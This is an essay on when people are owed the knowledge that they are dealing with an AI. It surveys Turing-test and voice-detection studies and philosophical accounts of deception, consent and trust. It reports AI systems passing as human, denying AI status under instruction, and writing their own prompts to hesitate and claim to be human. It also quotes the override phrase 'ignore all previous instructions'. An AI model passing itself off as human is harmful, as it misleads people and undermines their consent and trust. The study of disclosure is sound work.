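# When people are owed the knowledge that they are dealing with an AI

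## What it means to deal with an AI without knowing it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now hold text and voice conversations that only humans could have held until a few years ago. They make bookings, negotiate prices, answer customers and reply to people in distress. Some of the people they talk to don't know that the other party is an AI. Telling them, either unprompted at the start or in answer to a question, is usually called disclosure. The moral question is when people have a claim to that knowledge, that is, in which kinds of interaction it matters that the other party is an AI.

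The owner of a small restaurant could deal with an AI three times in one day without knowing it. In the morning she takes a phone booking for a table for four. At lunch, after haggling over a messaging app, she agrees to sell her old van for two hundred pounds less than she had been asking, because the buyer hesitated and seemed anxious about the price. In the evening she reads a long, kind reply to her online post about her father's death. A week later she learns that an AI made the booking, negotiated for the van and wrote the reply.

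The booking gives her little to complain about, since four people came and ate. The van is a harder case, because although she agreed to the price and received the money, she gave the discount to spare the feelings of someone who was not there. The message may trouble her most, although she lost nothing by it and its wording is the same as when it comforted her. But how strongly she feels does not settle whether anyone has wronged her. She might resent the booking call merely because she dislikes machines, or shrug off the van despite having a fair grievance. She needs a reason why the use of an AI should matter in one exchange and not in another.

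In such a case, the counterpart is the party a person is talking, dealing or arguing with. AI status is the fact that the counterpart is an AI. The principal is the person or organisation the AI acts for, such as the diners who wanted a table or the man who wanted a van. The principal behind the message of comfort is less clear, which may be part of what troubles her.

In *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, the computer scientists Harel and Marron (2023) considered what people would do with the answer to the question "Am I interacting with a human or with a machine?" They set aside whether the machine is intelligent and said little about how to find out the answer. A person who knows she is dealing with a machine may be more curt, look harder for patterns in its behaviour, or report a fault more readily than she would criticise a human. Harel and Marron also allowed that in some areas the answer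 might not affect behaviour, and that in a few it might be right to hide it, for instance when a trainee therapist practises on a simulated patient.

Whether a person or a machine produced a stand-alone text, picture or medical diagnosis is a separate question, which labels on images and articles answer. Someone who reads an article is not in an exchange with it, because nobody is responding to her, making her an offer or adjusting to what she has just said. A closer case is a person who reads aloud words that a machine composed, or a doctor who sees a patient while an AI listens in and advises. In both cases, the listener or patient is still dealing with a human being who can answer for what is said, though she might care who wrote the words, as she might if a friend drafted a letter of condolence with AI help.

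### Four ways of not knowing

An AI passes when someone takes it for a human being. Often it only has to leave unsaid that it is an AI. When an AI phones a restaurant to book a table and gives a name and a time, the owner, who has taken bookings from people for years, assumes the caller is a person, though nobody has told her anything false. Whether silence misleads depends a good deal on the setting, since a visitor to a chatbot's own website expects a chatbot, while someone who answers the phone generally expects a human caller.

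An AI may not only leave people uninformed that it is an AI but also show signs they associate with one another, such as an "um" before the answer, a typing error or a laugh. A recent example is Dessa, a voice model from the payments company Block. In *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) writes that the model listens while it talks, interrupts and laughs mid-sentence because Block trained it only on recordings of human conversation. A company may give an AI such signs without wanting to mislead anyone. Croucher grants that elderly people who call a health line may find a natural voice easier to deal with. But a laugh that puts a caller at ease can also lead her to believe that she is talking to a person.

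Denial happens when someone asks whether she is talking to a person and the AI answers that she is. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts the possible replies into explicit disclosure, ambiguous responses and outright denial. One of its examples of an ambiguous response is "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything." In the paper's tests, one line of instruction was enough to suppress honest answers almost entirely. The paper also distinguishes AI status from role. "Are you a human?" has one true answer, but "Are you a maths tutor?" or even "Are you my girlfriend?" asks about a part the AI can play, so it can say yes without denying that it is an AI.

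A person can also learn that she is dealing with an AI and then forget it. Gausen and colleagues point out that warnings lose their effect through habit and inattention, and in January 2026 they found the notices on two well-known chatbot sites set in conspicuously small type. A user who reads such a notice and later forgets cannot fairly say that the company hid the fact from her. She can say at most that it did too little to keep her aware of it.

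These differences affect blame much more than they affect what the person needed to know. A denial is a falsehood that somebody set up or failed to prevent, while silence may be innocent. But the restaurant owner who takes a silent AI for a human holds the same false belief as one who asked and was lied to, and any decision she based on it is equally exposed to the error.

### From chatbot sites to ordinary phone lines

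For most of the short history of chatbots, people knew they were dealing with a machine because they had gone to a website or spoken to a device on the kitchen counter to use one. Gausen and colleagues describe how this is changing as developers sell voice and text systems that businesses can connect to their phone lines, apps or messaging accounts. Customers who use those channels may well expect a human. A phone call also has no screen to display a label, so callers have to learn from the conversation whether they are speaking to an AI.

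Customers can also use AI to contact businesses. On 17 November 2026, Google announced that its assistant Gemini can make phone calls for its users, with a free rollout in six countries, according to *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026), a Chicago consultant's advice to small businesses. The assistant can call a shop, wait on hold and make an appointment. If such calls become common, disclosure will concern not only companies that use AI with their customers but also anyone who has an assistant book a haircut, because the receptionist may not know the caller is an AI.

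Sometimes both parties to a phone call are AIs. *FEND* (2026) examined 1,000 automated outgoing calls from a single calling programme and found that another AI answered 6.9% of them, mostly the call-screening feature that phone makers build into handsets. The figure would differ for other call lists. Still, it shows that AI answers calls on ordinary private lines, often because a manufacturer switched on a feature and not because anyone decided to have a machine take that particular call.

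### Whether people can tell

This is pressing because people mostly cannot recognise an AI in text when someone has set it up to pass as human. The standard experiment is the Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first circulated in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test on large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Their 284 participants, some students and some paid online workers, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The judge saw both conversations side by side and knew that exactly one was with a machine.

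The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges then picked it as the human in 73% of games, where guessing would have given 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, scored 56%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, so the judges could spot a weak machine. A score above 50% means that the program seemed more human than the people did. Jones and Bergen explain this apparent paradox by saying that the test measures how closely a counterpart fits the judge's idea of a human being and how far it departs from the judge's idea of an AI. Some judges chose ELIZA because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

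The persona mattered a great deal. When the models were told only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36% and Llama's to 38%. The models passed at the highest rates when somebody had decided to give them a human character, which makes it easier to say who is responsible. But even the 36% came from judges who could compare the model with a real person on the same screen, and whose only task was to find the machine. The restaurant owner had no such comparison and no reason to suspect anything, so she would probably do worse.

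The judges' best methods would also be of little use to her. The judges were most often right when they typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which few people will try on a customer. Small talk was the most common approach, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, did no better than the rest.

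Judges can mistake an AI for a person even when they have more than five minutes. When Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute games, judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. An earlier result had given some support to the objection that five minutes is too short. When Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), only one participant mistook an older model, of the GPT-4 generation, for a person.

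Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with no time limit. They expected the machine to fail, since models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose ChatGPT 5.2 instead and 3 could not decide. With so few judges, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart, and although a game lasted 30 to 100 minutes, it contained only about five questions on average. In 23 exchanges the judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two, and in most of the others the machine had written the slang.

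The instructions in that experiment also combined imitation with denial. They told the model to use incomplete sentences and minor hesitations, and to answer "human" if anyone asked. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote these instructions itself after the researchers described the test and asked for a suitable prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had commented on the earlier American study, suggesting that models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result suggests that models are getting better at working this out.

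The evidence on voices is more mixed, and much depends on whether people hear a sentence or a conversation. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played single recorded sentences to groups of 50 British listeners. In one experiment, listeners labelled copies of real people's voices as human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time; in another, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners labelled voices that the software had invented, rather than copied from a particular person, as human only about 40% of the time. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, including the real ones, which probably made them harder to tell apart. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, likewise found that participants identified AI voices correctly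 only about 60% of the time.

At least until recently, people could usually tell from a spoken conversation whether a speaker was an AI. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine speech systems for 20 to 60 seconds at a time and had 397 judges listen to these recordings and to conversations between humans. No system passed. Judges took the machines for human in 7 to 31% of cases, depending on the system, and real people in 87% of English conversations and 70% of Chinese ones. The systems followed the conversation well enough, but they sounded artificial because their rhythm was regular, their emphasis was weak, and they didn't say "um" or audibly breathe. Unlike in the text experiments, familiarity with AI helped protect judges from being fooled. The most familiar judges were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%.

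Li and colleagues had gathered their judgments by September 2025, and developers have since been adding the signs whose absence made AI recognizable. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the same pauses and filler words into scam-call scripts for human and AI voices. Listeners relied on those cues and were right only 37.5% of the time, which is below chance. The exact figure deserves little weight, because only 22 people took part and the clips lasted ten to fifteen seconds. But listeners misjudged both kinds of voice, and most took five of the eight human recordings for AI.

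Timing may be a clue that is harder to remove. Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, tested speech systems at moments in real conversations where one person had paused and the other had kept quiet. In the main test, the commercial systems kept quiet at no more than 2% of these pauses, and when it was their turn they spoke for longer than the person had. That result reflects the systems' settings for detecting silence, and no listener rated the outcome, so we don't know whether a caller would notice. Dessa's makers are trying to fix this weakness, but the public has so far heard mainly hand-picked demonstrations. None of these voice studies put an unsuspecting person on a live call, which was the restaurant owner's situation.

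### When the fact is material

If the restaurant owner cannot find out whether she is dealing with an AI by listening or reading carefully, she depends on someone telling her. That alone does not oblige anyone to tell her, because people regularly deal with one another without knowing many facts, and most of that ignorance is harmless.

A fact is material when it bears on a person's decision in a way that gives her a claim to know it. A cracked engine block, for example, is material to the sale of a van. But a fact can change someone's decision without being material. A buyer might refuse to deal with supporters of a rival football club, and the seller would still do nothing wrong by keeping quiet about football. So even if people would have acted differently had they known they were dealing with an AI, it does not follow that they were owed that knowledge. There must also be a reason why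 their caring about it creates a claim on anyone else.

There are three accounts of what that could be. The first is about deception, where somebody caused her false belief that she was dealing with a person, or took advantage of it. The second is about consent, and whether her agreement to the price, or to the conversation itself, still counts as her own choice if it rested on that belief. The third is about trust. Some exchanges are valuable because a person with good will or commitment is on the other side, and if nobody is there, she has not received what she thought she was receiving, even if every word was true. The reply about her father's death is the clearest candidate for an exchange of this kind.

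## When a false belief about the counterpart is deception or spoils consent

On the deception account, a person has a complaint because of how she came to hold her false belief. A speaker lies if she asserts something she believes to be false. She misleads if she says only true things but steers her listener to a false conclusion. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes when he knows everyone will. A speaker withholds a fact if she does not mention it, and this is often innocent. Dougherty (2013) points out in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* that he has not told his readers what colour his eyes are, but he has not deceived them about it.

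Silence about a fact misleads when people expect anyone in the speaker's position to mention it. Dougherty writes that if everyone expects a sexual partner to disclose an infection, saying nothing can convey that there is none. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) describes a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one. The doctor tells no lie but deceives the patient, who naturally assumes the list is complete.

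By this standard, the AI that phoned the restaurant did not clearly mislead the owner merely by not saying it was an AI. Human callers have never announced that they are human, so she had no reason to infer anything from the silence. The diners may have known that she would take the caller for a person. Taking advantage of a mistake can be unfair, but that is different from causing one. If AI callers begin to routinely identify themselves, however, people will reasonably assume that a caller who says nothing is human, and silence will be more misleading than it is now.

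Philosophers have traditionally held that to deceive someone, you must intend to give them a belief you think is false. This requirement is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, and sometimes no human has the relevant intention either. Tarsney notes that if a political campaign has an AI write a separate message to each voter, the messages may contain falsehoods that nobody on the staff knows about.

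### Danaher's three kinds of robot deception

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* offers one way to avoid the problem. It argues that a robot deceives if it gives a signal, through speech or humanlike looks or behaviour, that violates what people usually expect of such signals, and if this serves an ulterior purpose, whether the robot's own or that of somebody behind it. Danaher therefore recommends always asking whose motives the signals serve, which for an AI on the phone usually means asking about its principal.

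Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception by what the deceptive signal is about. External state deception concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot gives a patient a false picture of her health to sell her unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, a robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state it lacks, such as affection. In hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity it has. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps filming her.

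Passing does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Danaher mentions that a robot can give false signals about its identity, but he defines his categories by capacities and inner states, and his main examples involve people who know they are dealing with a robot. When an AI passes as human on the phone, its hesitations and laughs suggest a human life it does not have, which seems closest to superficial state deception. It also conceals abilities, such as keeping a perfect record of the call or holding the same conversation with a thousand other people, which seems to be hidden state deception.

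Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. We can't see into another person's mind, so we judge whether someone cares about us by how they behave. He thinks we should judge robots the same way, so if a robot consistently behaves like a friend, people are justified in treating its friendship as genuine. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) disagree in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*. They count even a chatbot's use of "I think" as deceptive, because in their view the system only performs calculations.

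Even if Danaher is right, his argument does not excuse passing an AI off as human. Behaviour may be the best evidence of whether someone cares, but there is better evidence of whether they are human. A man may behave exactly like a qualified surgeon without being one, and checking the medical register would settle the question. Similarly, the company that runs an AI caller knows that the caller is an AI, however human its behaviour seems.

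Danaher considers hidden state deception the worst kind because it can amount to betrayal. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit between thin relations, such as a sale under a contract, and thick relations, such as friendship and family. People in a thick relation share a history and a sense of belonging, and owe one another loyalty. Betrayal gives the person betrayed good reason to reconsider what the relation meant. If a companion robot laughs with its owner and shares her daily life while secretly collecting information about her for an advertiser, it uses her affection against her.

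This explains why passing as human could be a minor matter in a restaurant booking and a grave one in a year-long friendship. This account depends, however, on the claim that people can have thick relations with robots, which many would reject. Danaher replies that if such relations were all fake, we could not easily explain what is especially bad about a robot's betrayal. But this is easy to explain when someone thought her friend was human, because learning that the friend is an AI would itself give her reason to reconsider everything they had shared, whether or not an AI can be a friend.

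### Tarsney's definition and the case for stricter standards

Tarsney's definition considers neither purposes nor intentions, only the effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, she has seen all the available information that bears on the question and has had enough time to think about it, but she isn't assumed to reason well. Similarly, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

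Tarsney uses the listener's own informed judgment as the standard for deception so that AI developers do not decide what people ought to believe. If deception meant leading people away from the truth or the evidence, it would not be deceptive for an AI to hide reports of vaccine side effects to strengthen the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

Suppose the restaurant owner is 90% sure that any caller is a person, but would put the probability near zero for this caller if she had the facts. Under Tarsney's definition, the call is deceptive if the AI's hesitations and laughter raise her confidence to 99%, whatever anyone intended. It is not deceptive if a flat, synthetic voice lowers her confidence to 60%, although she still holds a false belief. A text message that leaves her at 90% is not deceptive either, so the definition does not count silence as deception when it leaves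 people's assumptions unchanged.

The example assumes that, under semi-ideal conditions, she would learn that the caller is an AI. But Tarsney uses "available" information to mean information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, and a company's files may be the only record of what a particular caller is. To cover AIs passing as human, the definition would have to include what the principal knows.

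Tarsney also argues that we should hold AI to stricter standards than people. We tolerate a lot of mild deception from one another. A lawyer tells the jury he is confident they will find his client innocent, and a carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a better one. This does limited harm because we expect it and are roughly equal in our ability to outwit one another. AI could undermine both conditions by producing personal messages for millions of people at once, and perhaps by persuading them more skilfully than any human could. Strict rules may also be easier to enforce against AI, since people can monitor its statements more closely and few would defend its right to lie.

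Danaher, by contrast, sees no reason to judge a falsehood about the outside world differently because a robot told it. He seems right about a single restaurant booking, because the AI has no great powers of persuasion to use, and the fact that a rule is easy to enforce does not show that the owner needs it. Tarsney's case is stronger when an AI is trying to change someone's mind. We can allow for a salesman's tricks because we know roughly what salesmen are like, but we can't allow for an AI's different abilities unless we know we are dealing with one. Tarsney would go further than a label and have AI-generated content include the model's name, the instructions it received and its full unedited output.

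### Two tests for autonomy

On the consent account, a person's false belief may prevent a decision from being fully their own, even if nobody deceived them. Marchegiani's *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, an essay for the 2024 Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics, applies this idea to false beliefs about whether one is dealing with an AI. She defines autonomy broadly as the ability to act according to one's values, which requires some knowledge of what one is doing. Since nobody can know everything about an action, she offers two tests for which facts a person needs to know.

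On the intention test, being wrong or ignorant about a fact hampers a person's autonomy in a decision if she needs to be right about that fact for her choice to match her intention. If she wants to go to Oxford and boards a train to Cambridge by mistake, her choice doesn't match her intention. If her train does go to Oxford but she wrongly believes that it continues to Manchester, the mistake does not hamper her autonomy, because she only wanted to get to Oxford.

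On the materiality test, being wrong or ignorant about a fact hampers a person's autonomy in a decision if a reasonable person in her position would take that fact into account. Marchegiani takes the test from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 British ruling on what doctors must tell patients. The ruling also counts a fact as material if the doctor should know that the particular patient would take it into account. Marchegiani drops this part as irrelevant to her argument, but it would protect someone who had made an unusual concern known, such as a customer who begins a call by saying that she wants to speak only to people.

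Marchegiani compares an undisclosed AI to the "hi mum" scam, in which a stranger texts a parent from an unknown number, pretends to be her child and asks for money. The parent pays to protect her child, so her mistake about the sender breaks the link between what she does and what she intends. No reasonable person would have paid if they had known who was asking. The scam therefore meets both tests, and Marchegiani argues that an undisclosed AI is a kind of "hi fellow human" scam that meets them too.

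Marchegiani's main example is Smith, who reports a spam post through a social media site's help chat without knowing that an AI is answering. Smith stays polite and patient, and she answers questions about how she uses the site. Marchegiani argues that politeness is reasonable only towards someone who can take offence, and that people share personal details partly because they expect a human listener to forget some of them and be discreet about the rest. A reasonable person would therefore want to know whether an AI was answering. Smith also fails the intention test, because she was polite out of concern for a fellow human being when no human was answering.

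The comparison with the scam is too strong, because the parent's whole purpose fails, whereas Smith wanted to report a spam post and did. Her politeness fails in its purpose only if she meant it for a human being's feelings. Many people are polite from habit, or because they would dislike themselves if they were rude, and their choice would match their intention just as well with an AI. The point about personal details is stronger, because Smith may have given away information she would otherwise have kept to herself. Marchegiani concludes that the mistake undermines the user's autonomy in the interaction as a whole, but her argument supports a narrower conclusion about particular decisions within it.

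### Deal-breakers

Even if a mistake makes a decision less autonomous, the person may still have given valid consent. Dougherty argues that consent fails whenever someone obtains it by deception about a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made the other person refuse. Deception about a feature the person merely dislikes is not enough. He is writing about sex, but he bases the argument on a general view of consent and illustrates it with milder cases. In one, Aisha asks to leave her dog in his flat. Knowing that he loathes Chihuahuas, she tells him it is a Great Dane, and he comes home to find a Chihuahua, which he had not agreed to let in.

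Dougherty explains this with his Intentions Thesis, that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. The limits of our intentions can be unspoken, so someone who agrees to take in a dog has not agreed to take in a rabid one, even if she never thought about rabies. It also doesn't matter whether other people find a deal-breaker trivial, because each person decides what to allow in her own home or to her own body. Dougherty holds that this is true even when her decision is based on prejudice.

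On Dougherty's view, the restaurant owner did not validly consent to the sale of her van if the AI deceived her about what it was and she would never have sold the van through an AI. If she would still have sold it, but at full price, the use of an AI was a deal-breaker only for the discount.

Several philosophers have replied that this view covers too much. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, points out that it extends to every area of life, and he finds this troubling because small deceptions help people get along. Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that deception about a deal-breaker invalidates consent but reject his explanation. After a good first date, they argue, there is very probably some fact about one person that would put the other off. If any such fact invalidates consent, the couple would have to spend an hour or more going through possible deal-breakers before they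 could have sex. Dougherty's explanation would also imply that many choices people later regret were never valid.

Dougherty discusses a hard case in which Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement, and neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that her consent was invalid and says that Candace's ignorance excuses her. Bromwich and Millum think the consent was valid, because Candace knew no more than Courtney and so could not use information to control Courtney's decision. In their view, deception invalidates consent when someone conceals a fact that they have reason to think would lead the other person to refuse. Their example is a woman who collects fifty dollars for child refugees but plans to keep it, knowing that the donor would refuse if told.

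Their account applies well to AI status, because a company that uses an AI caller knows that the caller is an AI and can hardly claim Candace's kind of ignorance. It may not know whether the person on the phone cares. Dougherty suggests that people with very unusual requirements, such as a man who will sleep only with Pisceans, may have to announce them. A person who asks whether she is talking to a human has given some notice that it matters to her. If she would have refused to deal with an AI, and the company had reason to think so, a false answer controls her decision in the way Bromwich and Millum describe.

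Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, objects that deal-breakers vary in strength. A weak one is only just enough to make a person refuse, and she might easily have agreed even if she had known, while a strong one is something she would have refused to accept in almost any circumstances. Manson defends the view that only deception about strong deal-breakers invalidates consent, just as a mild threat does not excuse someone in the way a threat to her life does. Bromwich and Millum answer that a deceiver controls a decision just as much when the missing fact would only just have changed it, because changing the decision is all he needs to do.

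Manson also distinguishes between permitting a kind of person to do something and permitting a particular person to do it on a false assumption about them. If a woman puts out clothes marked "for the homeless", a professor who takes them wrongs her. But if she mistakes a scruffy professor called Bob for a homeless man and leaves him a parcel with his name on it, Bob may take it. Similarly, a customer who agrees to answer "your questions" has permitted this caller to ask them, even if she wrongly assumes that it is human. However, Bob did nothing to cause the woman's mistake, whereas an AI that sighs and laughs may have caused the customer's, so the example is less helpful in that case.

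On other views, consent depends on what exactly someone agreed to. The conference abstract *Sexual Deception* (2023) reports that Green argued in 2020 that only deception about the nature of the interaction invalidates consent. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, argue that in the serious cases people do give valid consent, but to something other than what happened, and that conventions of language help to mark the difference. On either view, the restaurant owner consented to what happened, because she agreed to take a booking and took one. Someone who agrees to "a chat with one of our nurses" and gets an AI has a better case for saying they didn't consent to the chat they had.

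### Whether a reasonable person would always want to know

A fact is a deal-breaker only if the person would have refused had she known it, but it is material if a reasonable person would give it any weight. Since learning that she is dealing with an AI takes almost no effort, a reasonable person might always prefer to know, and AI status would then be material in every exchange, even a call about a shop's opening hours. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) notes a similar difficulty with the view that manipulation is hidden influence. If influence counts as hidden whenever people aren't told how it came about, then any undeclared AI-generated influence would count as manipulation.

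The test applies to individual decisions, so AI status can be relevant to some decisions in a call and not to others. A caller who asks when a shop closes may be curious about who is answering, but she will decide when to set out based on the closing time. The same caller might reasonably consider whether she is talking to an AI when deciding whether to explain that she needs the shop's wheelchair ramp because of a recent operation.

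The medical setting also limited the test in ways that other settings may not. Patients consent to risks to their own bodies and depend on doctors for information about those risks. Marchegiani thinks technology companies have a similar advantage over users in power and knowledge, and sometimes they do. But a man whose AI assistant books his haircut has no great power over the barber. The barber might still act differently if he knew he was dealing with an AI, perhaps by speaking more briefly, but this alone does not give him a claim to know. He has that claim only if something more than his convenience depends on whether he is dealing with an AI, such as money, privacy or a purpose that the AI would defeat.

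### A phone survey about buses

Suppose a town council hires a firm to ask residents about bus routes. The firm's AI phones them, explains the survey truthfully and asks permission to store their answers. It has a natural voice and remarks that it has been a long afternoon. Nobody asks whether it is human. Anna wants more buses and would have answered anyone. Ben was about to hang up but stayed because he felt sorry for the interviewer. Carol wants more buses too, but she refuses to answer machines because she wrongly believes the council ignores whatever an AI collects.

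| Test | Anna | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney: was the call deceptive about AI status? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intention test: did the mistake hamper autonomy? | No | Yes | No |
| Materiality test: did the mistake hamper autonomy? | Yes, if a reasonable person would weigh AI status | Same as Anna | Same as Anna |
| Dougherty: was the permission valid? | Yes | No | No |
| Manson: was the permission valid? | Yes | Probably | Depends on how firm her refusal is |
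| Bromwich and Millum: was the permission valid? | Yes | No, if the firm had reason to expect his reaction | No, if the firm had reason to expect her refusal |

Dougherty treats Ben and Carol alike because both would have hung up. The intention test separates them, since the tired person Ben meant to be kind to did not exist, while Carol did get her views to the council, as she intended. The materiality test cannot distinguish between the three residents, because it concerns what a reasonable person would consider, not what moved any of them. On the view Manson defends, Ben's permission probably stands, because he was wavering and so his deal-breaker was weak. Carol's might not, if she would have refused whatever anyone told her. That view could therefore protect her mistaken rule better than his kindness, which seems backwards.

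Carol's case also shows how differently the tests treat a preference based on an error. Dougherty would respect her refusal despite the error. On Tarsney's definitions, the call deceived her but did not manipulate her, because she would have been glad to answer had she known all the facts. The materiality test disregards her error only if it is unreasonable. If the council had ignored such answers until last year, and most residents had not heard of the change, a reasonable person might well share her belief and take into account whether the caller was an AI.

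Carol's reason is mistaken, but that does not give the firm a good reason to hide that the caller is an AI. The firm could tell her this and add that the council reads every answer, which would correct her error and leave the decision to her. But some people in Carol's position would hang up before they heard that the council reads the answers.

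## When an interaction depends on the counterpart being a person

The reply to her post troubles the restaurant owner. If she has a complaint, it is that she took the reply as a sign that someone cared about her loss, when nobody did. Deception and consent don't quite explain this, since the reply may not have contained any false statements and she didn't agree to anything because of it. The trust account is meant to explain this kind of complaint.

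### Trust and reliance

Much of the modern philosophy of trust starts from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. We can rely on other people's habits, fears or self-interest, but when we trust someone, Baier argued, we depend on their good will towards us. Suppose somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, and customers have to keep buying there. They can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits, but they trust the shopkeeper only if they also think he wants them to be safe.

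The difference between trusting people and relying on their habits shows when something goes wrong. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had depended on his routine and not on his good will. Someone who trusts another person gives him an opportunity to harm her and is confident that he won't take it, so he betrays her if he does.

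General good will may not be enough for trust, since a person can wish everyone well and take no notice of anyone in particular. In 1996 the philosopher Karen Jones added that we must also expect the other person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her," a condition Cogley quotes in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*. Our dependence need not outweigh everything else. A friend who has agreed to drive someone home from hospital may cancel because her child is ill, but if she would cancel over a slight inconvenience, we can't trust her with the job.

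The draft paper *From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains why people need a concept of trust as well as one of reliance. We can make a river less dangerous by building embankments, but the river cannot take into account that anyone depends on it. Share traders anticipate one another's decisions, but none of them expects the others to help. But people can also notice that someone is counting on them and treat that as a reason to act.

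Karen Jones wrote that her old car was "reliable rather than trustworthy", since we can only trust things that have wills, in a passage that Nickel quotes in *Trust in Technological Systems* (2011). A chatbot is a harder case than a car, because its next answer may well be more careful if someone tells it that she is counting on it. The trust account assumes that the chatbot produces fitting words without caring that she depends on it. Danaher, who would judge a robot's friendship by its consistent behaviour, might not accept that assumption.

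### Attitudes and claims between people

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), a lecture about free will and moral responsibility, starts from the importance of other people's attitudes. Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Similarly, I am grateful to someone who meant to help me, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit me. Good manners and much of what we call kindness benefit us mainly or entirely through the attitude they show. A condolence message, for example, offers little besides its kindness, whereas a free meal feeds a hungry person whoever provides it.

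Gratitude, resentment and forgiveness belong to what Strawson called the participant attitude, which we take when we are involved with someone as a fellow human being. He contrasted it with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We tend to take the objective attitude towards very young children or people with a severe mental illness, and we can take it towards anyone for a while, perhaps to escape the strain of a difficult relationship. It can include pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that we can negotiate with someone we see this way, but can only pretend to reason with him.

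Strawson was not writing about machines, but if he is right about what these attitudes presuppose, a person who mistakes an AI for a human will adopt the participant attitude towards something that cannot take part in the relationship. She may be grateful to it, or worry that she offended it. She can still be grateful to whoever the AI was acting for, but only if they meant to help her.

Darwall describes a closely related dependence in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007). Suppose a man is standing on your foot. If you grimace, he may see your pain and want it to stop. That gives him a reason to move, but anyone who could relieve your pain would have the same reason, and you need not address him. If you instead demand that he get off, you claim the authority to make that demand. If he accepts that claim, he accepts that he is answerable to you and that you may complain if he doesn't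 move. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him second-personal, because it exists only through the claims that people can address to one another.

It makes sense to hold someone answerable only if he can see for himself that the demand is justified and hold himself to it. According to Darwall, this applies even between unequals. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups outranks him, but by ordering rather than forcing him, she treats him as someone who can recognise her authority and freely act on it. A delivery robot that has stopped on a woman's foot might move when she shouts because its makers programmed it to, but it would do so without recognising that she had any right to demand this.

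### The trust test

These accounts suggest that AI status matters when the value of an exchange lies in someone caring about the person, recognising her or being accountable to her, and the AI cannot do so. One way to test for this is to imagine an AI taking the human counterpart's place, with every word and practical result unchanged, and ask whether the person would still be missing something important. If she would, anyone who uses an AI without telling her is inviting her to trust someone who isn't there.

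Heesen argues in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective* (2026) that people who talk to one another expect a speaker to mean what she says and to want mutual understanding. AI companions raise these expectations by imitating recognition and reciprocity, although in Heesen's view they have no inner life and are capable of neither. She therefore thinks people need labels to know which expectations they can hold a counterpart to.

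Whether someone needs to know that a promise came from an AI depends partly on who can keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which one person depends on another to bring lunch. Without a commitment, this is only reliance. But if the two enjoy eating together and have talked about tomorrow's lunch in a way that amounts to a commitment, the one who goes hungry may reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. When a shop's AI promises a refund by Friday, the shop can be bound by that promise, so the customer loses little by not knowing that an AI wrote it. But if an AI promises to think of someone on the day of her father's funeral, nobody else can keep that promise for it.

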